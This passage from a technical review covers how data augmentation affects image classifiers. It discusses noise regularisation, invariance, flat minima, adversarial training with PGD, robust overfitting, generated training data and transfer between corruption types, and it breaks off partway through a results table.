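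where $q$ runs over the examples, $k$ over the outputs and $j$ over the inputs. The slopes of a linear model are its weights, so for that model the formula gives the earlier result, halved.

Earlier work had found a penalty with a second term, which depends on the curvature of the network's output and can be negative. Bishop showed that this term vanishes at the minimum, apart from corrections that are negligible when the noise is small, because the network's output there matches the average correct answer for each input. The argument requires small noise, plentiful data and a network flexible enough to represent the best answer. For the linear model, the result is exact for noise of any size.

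Bishop's paper contains a derivation but no experiment. The derivation gives good reason to expect that a network trained with slight noise will tolerate slight noise. But it relies on an approximation for small changes, and a rotated or repainted photograph differs far too much from the original for that approximation to hold. The derivation therefore does not cover most of the methods developers use.

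The linear model suggests what other alterations might do. For any random alteration ξ that averages to zero, the penalty is the average of $(w\cdot\xi)^2$. A developer who varies only the brightness therefore penalises only the model's sensitivity to brightness.

### Averaging over symmetries

If dogs face left in photographs as often as they face right, mirroring the photographs does not change their distribution. Chen and colleagues call this exact invariance and show that augmentation then reduces variance, or how much a result depends on which examples the developer happened to collect.

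Take any quantity $f(X)$ computed from the data $X$, such as a loss, a gradient or an estimate. Let $\bar f(X)$ be its average over all the transformations $g$ (here, the original and its mirror image). Under exact invariance both have the same mean, and their variances obey

$$\text{Var}\,f(X)=\text{Var}\,\bar f(X)+\mathbb{E}_X\big[\text{Var}_g\,f(gX)\big]$$

Part of the variance comes from differences between versions of the same example. Averaging over those versions removes only that part, so it can't increase the variance. For instance, if most of the dogs in a small collection of images happen to face left, mirroring the images stops the model from treating that direction as a feature of dogs.

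Chen and colleagues simulated lists of 100 measurements whose true values read the same forwards and backwards, as a rough model of a symmetrical face. Each measurement had an error with variance 1. Averaging each measurement with its mirror partner cut the mean squared error from about 1 to about 0.5, as expected when two independent errors are averaged. More symmetries can reduce the error further. In an idealised linear regression with $p$ interchangeable inputs, averaging the estimates over every ordering of the inputs divides the error by $p$.

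By this argument, augmentation should help most when data are scarce, because variance is largest then. Chen and colleagues trained ResNet-18, a smaller version of ResNet-50, on all of CIFAR-10 and on half of it, repeating the experiment 15 times. Crops and mirror images improved accuracy in both cases, but more with half the data.

An assumed invariance can also be false. On a chest X-ray, for example, the heart usually lies to one side of the middle, so the two sides differ in brightness. Suppose the true difference is $d$ and each side's measurement has an error variance of 1. A developer who averages the sides halves the variance but shifts each side's estimate by $d/2$, so the mean squared error changes from 1 to $\tfrac12+\tfrac{d^2}{4}$. If $d$ is 1, the false assumption still reduces the error, to 0.75, but if $d$ is 2, it raises the error to 1.5.

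With more data, the mistake accounts for a larger share of the error. With 100 X-rays, the error variance of each side's average is 0.01, and averaging the sides lowers it to 0.005. The bias doesn't shrink as X-rays are added, so a difference of only 0.2 between the sides raises the total error from 0.01 to 0.015. An alteration that helped a developer with a small data set can therefore harm the same system after the data set has grown.

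Chen and colleagues prove a general version of this trade-off. They bound the bias by the Wasserstein distance between the original and transformed data, which is the smallest average distance the examples must move to turn one distribution into the other. They conclude that augmentation may not always help when the invariance is only approximate. The rotated 6 is an extreme case. If 6s and 9s are equally common and the developer turns half of each upside down without changing the labels, shapes that look like a 9 will carry the label 6 as often as the label 9, however much data the developer adds.

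The invariance argument explains clean accuracy better than robustness, because lower variance helps with new data from the same source. It can explain robustness to small shifts of the image, for example, only if training on shifted images also makes the model ignore shifts, which it may not do. Hendrycks and colleagues cite earlier findings that networks trained on shifted images remain highly sensitive to a shift of a single pixel.

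The argument also does not cover added noise, which always changes the distribution of a data set. Chen and colleagues regard training with noise as a fundamentally different technique that smooths the model instead of using a symmetry, so their account complements Bishop's.

### Flat minima: the theory

Yoo and Yoon set out to explain robustness to any kind of shift for most kinds of augmentation, excluding methods that change the label, such as mixup. Their explanation concerns the parameters at which training ends. The model is at a flat minimum if the loss stays low when these parameters change slightly, and at a sharp minimum if the loss rises quickly.

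They start from an assumption about the augmentation policy. Around each original $x$ there must be a ball of some radius $r>0$ in which the policy can produce every possible image:

$$q(\tilde x\mid x)>0\quad\text{for all }\lVert\tilde x-x\rVert\le r$$

Theorem 1 connects changes in the input with changes in the parameters. Suppose a model has one weight, $f(x)=wx$, with weight 2 and input 3. Raising the weight by 0.1 changes the output from 6 to 6.3, and so does raising the input by 0.15. In a larger model, any parameter change of size $a$ has the same effect on the output as some input change of size at most $\rho a$. The factor $\rho$ is the strongest effect that a parameter change of size 1 can have on the output, divided by the weakest effect of an input change of size 1, taken at the training example where this ratio is largest.

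Theorem 2 concerns the least flat of the models that fit the training data perfectly. Without augmentation, a sufficiently flexible model can be correct on every training image but wrong on images right next to them, and such a model has no flatness. If the augmentation policy covers a ball of radius $r$, a model with zero loss on the augmented data must be correct throughout the ball. By Theorem 1, its loss then stays at zero for every parameter change up to $r/\rho$.

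**Theorem 3** turns flatness into a limit on the error under a distribution shift. With high probability,

$$\text{error on shifted data}<\text{loss on augmented training data}+\tfrac12\,\text{Div}+\text{complexity term}$$

Div measures how much the training distribution and the shifted distribution differ. The complexity term shrinks as the radius $r$ grows, so Yoo and Yoon expect wider coverage to give more robustness.

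The proofs treat the network as linear for small changes, and the guarantee is weak in practice. Yoo and Yoon measured the two effects on CIFAR-100 as 52.56 and 0.20. These values make ρ about 263, so a ball of radius 0.5 guarantees flatness only for parameter changes up to about 0.002, though Yoo and Yoon judged that the values keep the bound from being loose. Theorem 2 also compares the worst possible models, which may be unlike those that training finds.

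Theorem 3 has a larger gap. Div depends on the original and shifted data but not on the augmentation, so making the alterations resemble the shift does not in itself lower the bound. If corruption is so heavy that corrupted images hardly ever look like clean ones, half of Div is close to its maximum of 1, and the bound allows an error rate of 100%. The theorems are better read as a reason to look for a connection between coverage, flatness and robustness than as proof that the connection is strong enough to matter.

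### Flat minima: the measurements

Yoo and Yoon looked for that connection by testing five methods: AugMix, RandAugment, PixMix, DeepAugment and StyleAug, which repaints images in random styles. They measured the pixel distance from each altered image to its original and counted how many altered images were close to their originals.

They also measured flatness in three ways. Noise sensitivity is 1 divided by the largest random parameter noise that changes the loss by no more than 0.05. Averaged loss is the mean loss after random noise of a fixed size has been added to the parameters. Sharpness describes how readily the loss rises near the minimum. Lower values mean a flatter minimum on all three. These are the results for a network called WideResNet-40-2, averaged over three training runs:

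| Method | Altered images within 0.5 of the original, CIFAR-100 (%) | Noise sensitivity, CIFAR-100 | Averaged loss, CIFAR-100 | Sharpness, CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100-C error (%) | CIFAR-10-C error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | – | 179.92 | 2.37 | 8.98 | 59.05 | 30.54 |
| AugMix | 9.93 | 155.74 | 1.87 | 8.35 | 42.64 | 15.24 |
| RandAugment | 3.78 | 151.15 | 1.67 | 7.95 | 46.59 | 19.65 |
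| PixMix | 0.12 | 136.07 | 1.40 | 8.00 | 35.14 | 10.57 |
| DeepAugment | 0.01 | 71.56 | 2.38 | 13.49 | 62.34 | 31.92 |
| StyleAug | 0.00 | 135.48 | 3.39 | 42.82 | 70.92 | 30.50 |

The methods in the table fall roughly into two groups. AugMix, RandAugment and PixMix all produce some images close to the originals, and all three gave flatter minima and fewer errors on corrupted images than the baseline. DeepAugment and StyleAug produce almost no such images, and neither helped much on these tests. However, part of the improvement was general and not limited to corrupted images. AugMix lowered the error on CIFAR-10-C by 15.3 percentage points and the error on clean images by 5.4 points.

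Yoo and Yoon also claim that denser coverage brings a larger gain, but their own figures contradict this. AugMix puts about 80 times as many images near the originals as PixMix does, yet PixMix had the flatter minimum on all three measures and the lower error on both corruption tests. PixMix also beat AugMix on CIFAR-100-C with each of three other networks. Tests with deliberate attacks and changes of domain gave mixed results too.

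One possible reason is that the theory assumes there are altered images in every direction around the original, while the count measures only how far away they are. A CIFAR image consists of 3,072 numbers, and rotating or recolouring it moves it in only a few of the possible directions. Gaussian noise can move it in any direction, so it satisfies the assumption, while AugMix, strictly speaking, does not.

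On ImageNet, Yoo and Yoon used ResNet-18. The images are larger, so they counted altered images within a distance of 50.

| Method | Altered images within 50 of the original (%) | Averaged loss | ImageNet-C error (%) | Clean accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | – | 0.36 | 69.37 | 69.48 |
| AugMix | 3.17 | 0.35 | 69.34 | 69.33 |
| DeepAugment | 3.11 | 0.44 | 56.68 | 65.05 |
| PixMix | 1.69 | 0.35 | 61.51 | 66.86 |
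| RandAugment | 1.04 | 0.40 | 66.88 | 68.85 |
| StyleAug | 0.08 | 3.39 | 75.52 | 54.35 |

AugMix and DeepAugment have nearly the same coverage, but DeepAugment lowered the ImageNet-C error by 12.7 points and AugMix by 0.03. Flatness doesn't explain the difference either, since DeepAugment's averaged loss is higher than the baseline's. (Yoo and Yoon print the same PixMix error, 61.51%, for ImageNet-C and for a smaller benchmark called tinyImageNet-C, so one of the two could be a copying slip.)

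The AugMix result is surprising because Hendrycks and colleagues reported that AugMix reduced the mean corruption error on ImageNet-C from 80.6 to 68.4. They measured errors relative to AlexNet's, whereas Yoo and Yoon averaged the plain error rates but used the same name for the result. This explains why the baselines differ, but probably not why the gain disappeared. Dividing by AlexNet's errors only changes how much each corruption counts, so plain averaging could remove the gain only if AugMix raised the error on some corruptions by about as much as it lowered the error on others.

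Differences in training are a more likely cause. Hendrycks and colleagues used ResNet-50, while Yoo and Yoon used the smaller ResNet-18 and, to save time, trained it for 50 passes through the data instead of 90. They also ran the ImageNet experiment only once. Small networks and short training had also limited the benefit of mixup. But DeepAugment and PixMix did well under the same conditions, so the shorter training would have to hurt AugMix more than it hurt them.

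Leaving out AugMix's disagreement term would not fully explain the result, since the comparison in *PixMix* left it out and still found a clear improvement. Settling the matter would require training both networks for both lengths of time. Even if AugMix's missing gain was an accident of training, PixMix's lead on the CIFAR tests would still count against the claim about density.

Yoo and Yoon also tried combining methods. They expected DeepAugment and StyleAug to help little together because both leave the area around the original empty, but the combination had an error of 53.50% on CIFAR-100-C, 5.6 points below the baseline and much better than either method alone. Adding AugMix to DeepAugment reduced the error to 43.53%, which Yoo and Yoon attribute to AugMix filling the empty area. But AugMix alone had an error of 42.64%, so adding DeepAugment to it didn't help on this test.

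They still recommend coverage to developers as a quick check that takes little compute, and say that a model is highly likely to remain robust if altered images cover the neighbourhood well. A developer who followed this advice on ImageNet would have expected AugMix and DeepAugment to do about equally well. The check may help rule out some policies, but it can't replace a test on corrupted images.

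### Affinity and diversity

Pixel distance is a crude measure of how much an alteration matters. Mirroring a photograph changes almost every pixel, but a model may classify it just as easily. *Affinity and Diversity* (Gontijo-Lopes, Cubuk and colleagues, 2020) therefore measures alterations by their effect on a model.

Affinity describes how familiar the altered images are to a model $m$ trained without the alteration. It is the model's accuracy $A$ on altered validation images minus its accuracy on the originals:

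$$\text{affinity}=A(m,D'_{\text{val}})-A(m,D_{\text{val}})$$

If a model gets 90% of the original images right and 72% of the rotated ones, rotation has an affinity of −18 percentage points. Researchers measure robustness to corruptions with the same subtraction, so a low affinity means the ordinary model is not yet robust to that alteration.

Diversity measures how hard the altered data are to fit, using the average training loss at the end of training with the augmentation. This loss is higher when an alteration keeps producing new and difficult images than when it produces only a few easy variants.

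Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues tested 204 augmentations on CIFAR-10 and 223 on ImageNet, most of them single operations. Neither affinity nor diversity was enough by itself to predict accuracy. On CIFAR-10, for example, Cutout with a 16-pixel square had an affinity below −15 points but raised accuracy by more than 2 points over a baseline of 89.7%. Among augmentations with similar diversity, those with higher affinity did better. When affinity was similar, more diversity usually helped, so the best policies combine the two.

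One of their examples rotates images by 60 degrees with a probability that ranges from 10% to 90%. As the probability rises, affinity falls steadily, but accuracy rises and then falls. Accuracy is highest at intermediate probabilities, where the model sees enough rotated images to learn from them and enough upright ones for the training data to resemble the test data.

Two other findings support the view that augmentation acts as regularisation. First, altering each training image once and storing only the altered version did not improve accuracy. An alteration helped only if it increased the number of different images the model saw. Second, switching an augmentation off partway through training and finishing on clean images often raised accuracy further, and made some harmful augmentations useful. Switching off a penalty on large weights, which is the kind of penalty that noise produces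 in a linear model, had the same effect.

Affinity and diversity might explain why PixMix does better than AugMix despite its sparse coverage, since fractals add variety that altered copies of the same photograph lack. This is still a guess, because Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues tested neither method and measured accuracy only on clean images. The two measures also don't save a developer much work. Affinity requires only one model trained on clean data, but measuring diversity requires training a model with each augmentation, and the developer can then test that model's accuracy and robustness directly.

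## Does augmentation protect against deliberate attacks?

Ordinary augmentation gives little protection against a determined attacker, because it alters images at random while the attacker looks for the most harmful alteration. Adversarial training protects better because it includes such harmful alterations in the training data, but it takes far more computation and lowers accuracy on unaltered images. Even the best model on the main public leaderboard misclassifies about a quarter of attacked CIFAR-10 images.

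### Random and worst-case changes

Suppose a linear classifier multiplies the brightnesses of three pixels by the weights 0.05, −0.03 and 0.02, and outputs "dog" if the sum is positive and "cat" otherwise. For brightnesses of 100, 180 and 50, the sum is 5 − 5.4 + 1 = 0.6, so the output is "dog". An attacker who can change each pixel by up to 8 levels will darken the first and third pixels by 8 and brighten the second by 8. This lowers the sum by 8 × (0.05 + 0.03 + 0.02) = 0.8, to −0.2, and the output becomes "cat".

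If each pixel instead moves 8 levels up or down at random, there are eight equally likely patterns, and only the attacker's pattern changes the answer. Random changes are much less likely to change the answer in a larger image. If all 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR image have weights of the same size, random changes mostly cancel out and typically move the score by about √3072, or 55, times the effect of one number. The attacker's changes all move the score in the same direction, for a total of 3,072 times that effect.

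Yoo and Yoon tested five augmentation methods (AugMix, RandAugment, PixMix, DeepAugment and StyleAug) against two kinds of attack. One was an L-infinity attack, which limits the change to each pixel value, here to 8 of the 255 brightness levels (8/255). On CIFAR-10, the network trained without these methods got 98.48% of the attacked images wrong, and the networks trained with them got between 99.46% and 100% wrong. The PixMix network classified 95.75% of the clean images correctly.

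The other kind, an L2 attack, limits the overall distance between the original and the altered image. Under this attack, PixMix lowered the error on CIFAR-10 from 77.67% to 65.24% and AugMix lowered it to 70.68%, but DeepAugment and StyleAug raised it to about 91%. On ImageNet, no method lowered the L2 error by more than 0.8 points.

The L2 attack on CIFAR-10 was also much smaller. Its limit was 0.5, on a scale where 1 is the full brightness range, whereas changing all 3,072 numbers by 8/255 gives an L2 distance of about 1.74. Its 20 steps of 0.0125 could also move an image at most 0.25 from its starting point, half the limit. A more thorough attack would probably have raised these errors, so PixMix's gain is weak evidence of protection.

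### Training on the worst case

The augmented loss averages the penalty over random alterations of each example. Adversarial training replaces that average with a maximum:

$$\min_\theta\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le b}\;\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta),\,y_i\big)$$

The inner part searches for the change δ that makes the penalty largest, with each number changed by at most $b$. The outer part adjusts the model's parameters to reduce that largest penalty. The label $y_i$ stays the same, so this is still augmentation, but the policy depends on the model and changes as the model learns.

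Nobody can calculate the exact maximum for a large network, so developers approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD). The computer starts from a small random change and repeats this step, usually ten times:

$$\delta^{t+1}=\text{clip}_{[-b,\,b]}\Big(\delta^{t}+h\,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_\delta\,\ell(f_\theta(x+\delta^{t}),y)\big)\Big)$$

The attack moves every number by $h$ in whichever direction raises the penalty, then reduces any change larger than $b$ to $b$. Common settings for CIFAR-10 are 2/255 for $h$ and 8/255 for $b$.

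In the three-pixel example, suppose the penalty for a dog with score $z$ is $\ln(1+e^{-z})$, which is 0.438 at the original score of 0.6. The slope of the penalty for each pixel is −0.354 times the pixel's weight, which gives −0.018, 0.011 and −0.007. Each step uses only the signs of these slopes. If the steps start from the unaltered image, for simplicity, the first step of 2 levels changes the pixels to 98, 182 and 48, which lowers the score to 0.4 and raises the penalty to 0.513. After four steps, each pixel has changed by the maximum of 8 levels, the score is −0.2 and the penalty is 0.798. Clipping would undo a fifth step. The developer then trains the model on the image from the fourth step, still labelled "dog".

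For any linear classifier, the worst change lowers the score of the correct answer by $b$ times the sum of the weights' absolute values. Adversarial training therefore discourages a linear model from relying on many weak features, since an attacker can change all of them at once. Random noise led instead to a penalty on the squared weights, which is much milder when a model has many small weights.

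A neural network has no such shortcut. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) uses Danskin's theorem, a result from optimisation, to justify training on the attacked image as if it were an ordinary example. The theorem implies that, if the functions are smooth, the gradient at the worst-case image gives a direction that lowers the worst-case loss. But ten PGD steps only approximate the worst case, so the trained model comes with no guarantee.

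Testing is therefore a large part of the work. *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (Rice, Wong and Kolter, 2020) lists several defences that failed once researchers tried stronger attacks. Many researchers now use AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, and RobustBench, a public leaderboard that ranks models by their accuracy against those attacks. Below, "robust accuracy" means accuracy under AutoAttack unless a different attack is named.

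### Robust overfitting

Developers usually train ordinary networks for as long as they can because accuracy on new images rarely suffers, but Rice and colleagues found that long adversarial training can increase the error on attacked test images. On CIFAR-10, with attacks of 8/255, this error fell to 43.2% shortly after the first cut in the learning rate (the size of the training steps). It then climbed to 51.4% by the end of training, although the model kept improving on attacked training images. On ImageNet, with attacks of 4/255, the error rose from 62.7% to 85.5%. Rice and colleagues call this robust overfitting, and *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes the same pattern in a ResNet-18.

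The simplest remedy is to stop training early and keep the best version of the model. With early stopping, plain adversarial training had an error of 43.2%, which matched the 43.4% published for a newer method called TRADES. Much of the apparent progress in training methods came from choosing a good moment to stop. Rice and colleagues chose that moment using the test images, so the 43.2% is somewhat optimistic. They also tried Cutout and mixup, and neither did better than early stopping alone.

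### Augmentation with weight averaging

Those results suggested that augmentation beyond ordinary crops was no use in adversarial training. Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness*, found that it does help in combination with weight averaging. This keeps a second copy of the parameters, which moves slightly towards the current ones at each training step:

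$$\theta'_{\text{new}}=0.999\,\theta'+0.001\,\theta$$

The developer tests and uses the averaged copy. On CIFAR-10, with attacks of size 8/255, a WideResNet-28-10 with averaging reached 54.44% robust accuracy using ordinary crops and 57.50% using CutMix. For the larger WideResNet-70-16, CutMix raised robust accuracy from 57.17% to 60.07%. These tests used the attacks in AutoAttack and one more. Without averaging, CutMix reached only about 52.5% on the smaller network, no better than crops.

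Rebuffi and colleagues explain the combination by comparing versions of the model saved during one training run. With CutMix, robust accuracy stayed level late in training, but the mistakes changed. On 10,000 test images, three saved versions each made an average of 888 mistakes that the other two did not. Averaging the parameters works roughly like taking a vote among such versions. With crops alone, robust overfitting makes the later versions worse and worse, and the average includes them.

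The methods also ranked differently than in ordinary training. With averaging, mixup improved on crops by only 0.91 points, perhaps because blending two pictures destroys fine detail that CutMix leaves intact within each patch. Basic crops also had a large effect: without averaging, training on them instead of unaltered images raised WideResNet-28-10's robust accuracy from 42.27% to 53.66%.

### Generated images

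Generated data has brought larger gains. Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, used a diffusion model to produce up to 50 million extra CIFAR-10 images. The label of each image was the class they had asked the generator to draw. They mixed these images with the originals in every batch, keeping the amount of training per pass the same however many images they had generated. The results for WideResNet-28-10, against attacks of 8/255, show robust overfitting disappearing:

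| Generated images | Robust accuracy with early stopping (%) | Robust accuracy at the end of training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.37 | 45.29 |
| 100,000 | 58.85 | 53.42 |
| 200,000 | 59.91 | 59.11 |
| 1 million | 63.35 | 63.50 |
| 50 million | 64.53 | 64.51 |

The small network gained little beyond the first million images. Wang and colleagues reached 70.69% robust accuracy with WideResNet-70-16, 50 million images and longer training. The previous best without outside data was 66.11%, from a network of the same design trained with 100 million images from an older generator.

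The generator was trained only on the CIFAR-10 training set, so the gain did not come from new photographs. Image quality mattered. Training with a million rough images, made in five sampling steps, gave a robust accuracy of 57.78%, compared with 63.35% for a million made in 20 steps. For the runs with a million images, Wang and colleagues generated five million and kept the fifth that an ordinary classifier scored highest in each class, so the augmentation policy includes this filter as well as the generator.

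Once the training set included a million generated images, other augmentation stopped helping. CutMix gave 62.81%, RandAugment 63.12% and Cutout 63.30%, all slightly below the 63.35% from ordinary crops and mirror images. A likely reason is that CutMix had helped mainly by reducing robust overfitting, which the generated images had already removed.

Diffusion models may also be useful for more than making images. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) reports that adversarial training consistently improved, across the settings and data sets tested, when the classifier was also trained to match a diffusion model's internal representations.

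### How far scaling can go

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, asked how much further larger models and more generated data could take this approach. They trained networks of eight sizes on data sets of different sizes and quality and fitted formulas to the results. For a perfect image generator, one of these formulas reduces to

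$$L=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}+E$$

where $L$ is the loss on attacked images, $N$ the number of parameters in the model, $D$ the number of training images, and the other letters are constants found from the experiments. More parameters and more data shrink the first two terms, but $E$ remains.

According to the formulas, Wang and colleagues had used too large a model and too little data for their computing budget. A network with 79 million parameters instead of 267 million, trained on more images with the same computation, reached 71.59% accuracy. The best network, a WideResNet-94-16 trained on 500 million samples, reached 73.71% accuracy against attacks of 8/255.

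The same formulas predict a ceiling of about 90% robust accuracy, however much computation a developer uses. To find out why, Bartoldson and colleagues had three members of their team and the language model GPT-4 classify the 2,629 attacked images that fooled their best network. They judged 727 images invalid, meaning the picture no longer clearly showed the object named by its label. Some were ambiguous, and others clearly showed a different class. If people classified all the remaining test images correctly, their average accuracy would be 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling.

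Three colleagues are a very small sample, and a ceiling extrapolated from fitted curves is uncertain. But even a change of 8 levels per number does not always preserve an image's label, so the benchmark counts some reasonable answers as errors. Without the invalid images, the network's robust accuracy rises to 79.49%. Bartoldson and colleagues also have preliminary evidence that the attacks used in training create such images, which would mean that adversarial training sometimes teaches the wrong label.

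### RobustBench in 2026, and the cost in clean accuracy

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared the 186 adversarially trained models on RobustBench with ordinary models. The table's last column gives the average difference in clean accuracy between the listed models and ordinary models of the same or a similar design.

| Test and attack limit | Best robust accuracy (%) | Clean accuracy of that model (%) | Average clean-accuracy difference, all models (points) |
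|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | 75.28 | 93.60 | −7.59 |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 87.28 | 95.51 | −3.50 |
| CIFAR-100, L-infinity 8/255 | 44.78 | 75.13 | −17.47 |
| ImageNet, L-infinity 4/255 | 62.12 | 78.80 | −8.52 |

All four leaders use MeanSparse, a 2024 method that modifies a network after training. The CIFAR-10 record of 75.28% was set with a WideResNet-94-16, the same design that Bartoldson and colleagues had used, so the last 1.6-point gain probably did not come from new training data. The newest model on the leaderboard also dates from 2024. The lack of later entries may mean that progress has slowed, but it may equally mean that researchers have lost interest in these small, old benchmarks.

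The clean-accuracy differences are approximate. About half of the comparisons use a related network because nobody had published a figure for the exact one, and ordinary and robust models often differ in their training recipes too. The difference on CIFAR-100 shrinks to about 14 points when only exact matches are counted. Measuring the loss in clean accuracy properly would require new training runs that differ only in whether they include attacks.

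Generated images have reduced the loss of clean accuracy from adversarial training. Bunzel lists an ordinary WideResNet-28-10 at 96.0% on clean CIFAR-10 images. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, the adversarially trained version reached 84.55% without generated images and 91.24% with 50 million. The loss therefore fell from about 11 points to about 5, while robust accuracy rose by 10 points.

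### The cost in computation

Each PGD step requires its own pass through the network. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that a training step with a ten-step attack takes nine times as much computation as an ordinary one. Their best model required more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations, even though CIFAR-10 images are tiny. They estimate that matching human accuracy on attacked images would require about 10³⁰, roughly a billion times as many.

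Training with one-step attacks takes much less computation than training with multi-step attacks, but it can fail abruptly. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) compares one-step and ten-step training on CIFAR-100 at four attack sizes, using a small network. In the three easier settings, a one-step method came within about 1.1 points of ten-step training. In the hardest, its robust accuracy fell to zero, while a modified one-step method kept 3.46% and ten-step training 4.13%. A developer using one-step training therefore has to test the model at the attack size it needs to withstand.

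### Protection against other attacks

A model that resists one kind of attack may fail against another. The L-infinity limit of 8/255 allows all 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR image to change by up to 8 levels out of 255. The L2 limit of 0.5 allows a single number to change by about 127 levels if the rest stay the same. Neither set of permitted changes contains the other, so training on one doesn't cover all of the other.

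*Auto-ART* (2026) measured the difference by comparing the results of ten CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench's L-infinity list across attacks with different kinds of limit. The average worst-case gap was 23.5 percentage points. These were not the ten best models on the leaderboard, so the gap may be different for the current leaders.

Stickers and other visible changes fall outside both limits. A sticker on a road sign changes a few pixels by a large amount, so a robust accuracy of 75% at 8/255 doesn't show how well a model handles it. The same is true of fog and reduced contrast, which can also change pixels by far more than 8 levels. A developer who expects a particular kind of attack needs to include it in training and then test the model against a stronger version than it was trained on.

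## Does training on some corruptions help with others?

Training a model on one corruption usually helps with others that look similar. It helps much less with corruptions that look different, and can make the model worse on some of them. Developers can't train a model on every corruption it will encounter, so they need to know how far the benefit extends. Two early experiments had nearly opposite results, and later work suggests why.

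### Two experiments with noise

In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) trained ResNet-50 networks from scratch to sort ImageNet photographs into 16 everyday categories, such as dog, car and chair. Guessing would be right about 6% of the time. One network trained on ordinary colour photographs, and each of eight others trained on photographs altered in one way: greyscale, low contrast, blurring, removal of everything but fine detail, rotation, phase noise (which shifts the wave patterns that make up an image), salt-and-pepper noise or uniform noise. Salt-and-pepper noise turns random pixels black or white, while uniform noise adds a random number from a fixed range to each pixel.

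On the distortions they had trained on, these specialised networks did much better than human volunteers, who saw each image for a fifth of a second. The training sometimes helped slightly with other distortions and sometimes did harm. The two kinds of noise look much alike to people, but a network trained on either one did little better than guessing on the other.

Geirhos and colleagues then trained two more networks on everything except one kind of noise. Accuracy on the missing noise was 11% to 14%, compared with more than 70% for a network trained on it. They concluded that augmenting training data with distortions may not be enough to make a network robust to new ones.

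Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020), in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, found that training on noise can help with other corruptions. They took a ResNet-50 already trained on ordinary photographs and continued its training with Gaussian noise added to half of each batch. Of the noise strengths they tried, a standard deviation of about 0.5 worked best, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1.

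Training on Gaussian noise raised average accuracy on ImageNet-C from 39.2% to 49.4% and barely changed clean accuracy. Gaussian noise is one of the test corruptions, so Rusak and colleagues also calculated the average without the three noise types. That average rose from 42.3% to 47.1%. Accuracy increased from 27% to 38% under frosted-glass blur and from 53% to 62% under JPEG compression. It stayed at 39% under reduced contrast and fell from 46% to 44% under fog.

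Noise training also carried over between kinds of noise. Training on speckle noise, which is not among the 15 test corruptions, raised accuracy under impulse noise, which is similar to salt-and-pepper noise, from 24% to 49%. Adversarial noise training used a second network that learned to produce the noise that most reduced the classifier's accuracy, while the classifier trained on that noise. This method reached 50.4% accuracy on the whole benchmark but 47.0% with the noise types excluded, which was no better than training on plain Gaussian noise.

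### Why the results differed

Rusak and colleagues attribute the difference to the much heavier noise in the earlier study. Half of its eight levels of salt-and-pepper noise replaced at least half the pixels. Before adding uniform noise, Geirhos and colleagues also converted each image to greyscale and cut its contrast to 30%, which made the object harder to see.

Severity is a plausible explanation, but probably not a complete one. The noise that worked best for Rusak and colleagues was stronger than the strongest Gaussian noise in ImageNet-C (standard deviation 0.38). They also started from a trained network, and got worse results when they trained from scratch. They varied the strength of the noise only within their own set-up, so it isn't clear how much each difference between the two studies contributed.

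The two groups also judged success differently. Geirhos and colleagues compared their networks with specialist networks trained on the test distortion, while Rusak and colleagues looked for an improvement over ordinary training. Their network trained on Gaussian noise gained 4.8 percentage points in accuracy on non-noise corruptions but still got more than half of those images wrong, which falls well short of general robustness.

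*A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues, 2019) also left out one corruption at a time, using CIFAR-10-C. When impulse noise was left out, the network classified 90.2% of images with impulse noise correctly, compared with 54.3% after ordinary training. The remaining corruptions included the similar shot noise and speckle noise. Training without contrast still raised accuracy on contrast-corrupted images by 8 points. Training without fog raised accuracy on foggy images by less than 1 point, although the ordinary network already classified 90% of them correctly. Leaving out a corruption evidently matters much less when the training data contain a similar one.

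### High and low frequencies

Yin and colleagues looked for a property that would predict which corruptions benefit. An image can be written as a sum of wave patterns. Low frequencies describe gradual changes across the picture, and high frequencies describe changes from one pixel to the next. If $X$ is an image, $C(X)$ its corrupted version and $H$ a filter that keeps only the high frequencies, the share of the corruption that is high-frequency is

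$$\frac{\lVert H(C(X)-X)\rVert^2}{\lVert C(X)-X\rVert^2}$$

Suppose an image has only two pixels, and a corruption brightens them by 50 and 30 levels. This change has a shared part, which adds 40 to both, and an alternating part, which adds 10 to the first and subtracts 10 from the second. Only the alternating part is high-frequency, so the high-frequency share of the change, measured in squares, is (10² + 10²)/(50² + 30²), or about 0.06. If the corruption instead adds 50 to the first pixel and subtracts 30 from the second, the shared part is 10, the alternating part is 40, and the high-frequency share is about 0.94. Fog and reduced contrast are more like the first case, and random noise is more like the second.

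Yin and colleagues tested which frequencies a model depends on by adding one wave pattern at a time to the test images and measuring the errors. An ordinary network was sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. Training with Gaussian noise and adversarial training both made networks much less sensitive to high frequencies but more sensitive to the lowest ones.

The linear model of noise training suggests a reason. Natural images vary much more at low frequencies than at high ones. Suppose a low-frequency feature differs by 10 between dogs and cats, while a high-frequency feature differs by only 1. To make the two animals' scores differby 1, the model needs a weight of 0.1 on the first feature or 1 on the second. Noise adds a penalty proportional to the square of the weight, so the penalty for using the high-frequency feature is 100 times as large. The model therefore learns to rely on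 low frequencies, which fog and reduced contrast disturb.

These are some of the accuracies, in per cent, of a WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10-C. The AutoAugment policy omits brightness and contrast changes because both are in the test.

| Test images | Ordinary training | Gaussian noise | Adversarial training | AutoAugment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 96.3 | 93.7 | 87.3 | 96.9 |
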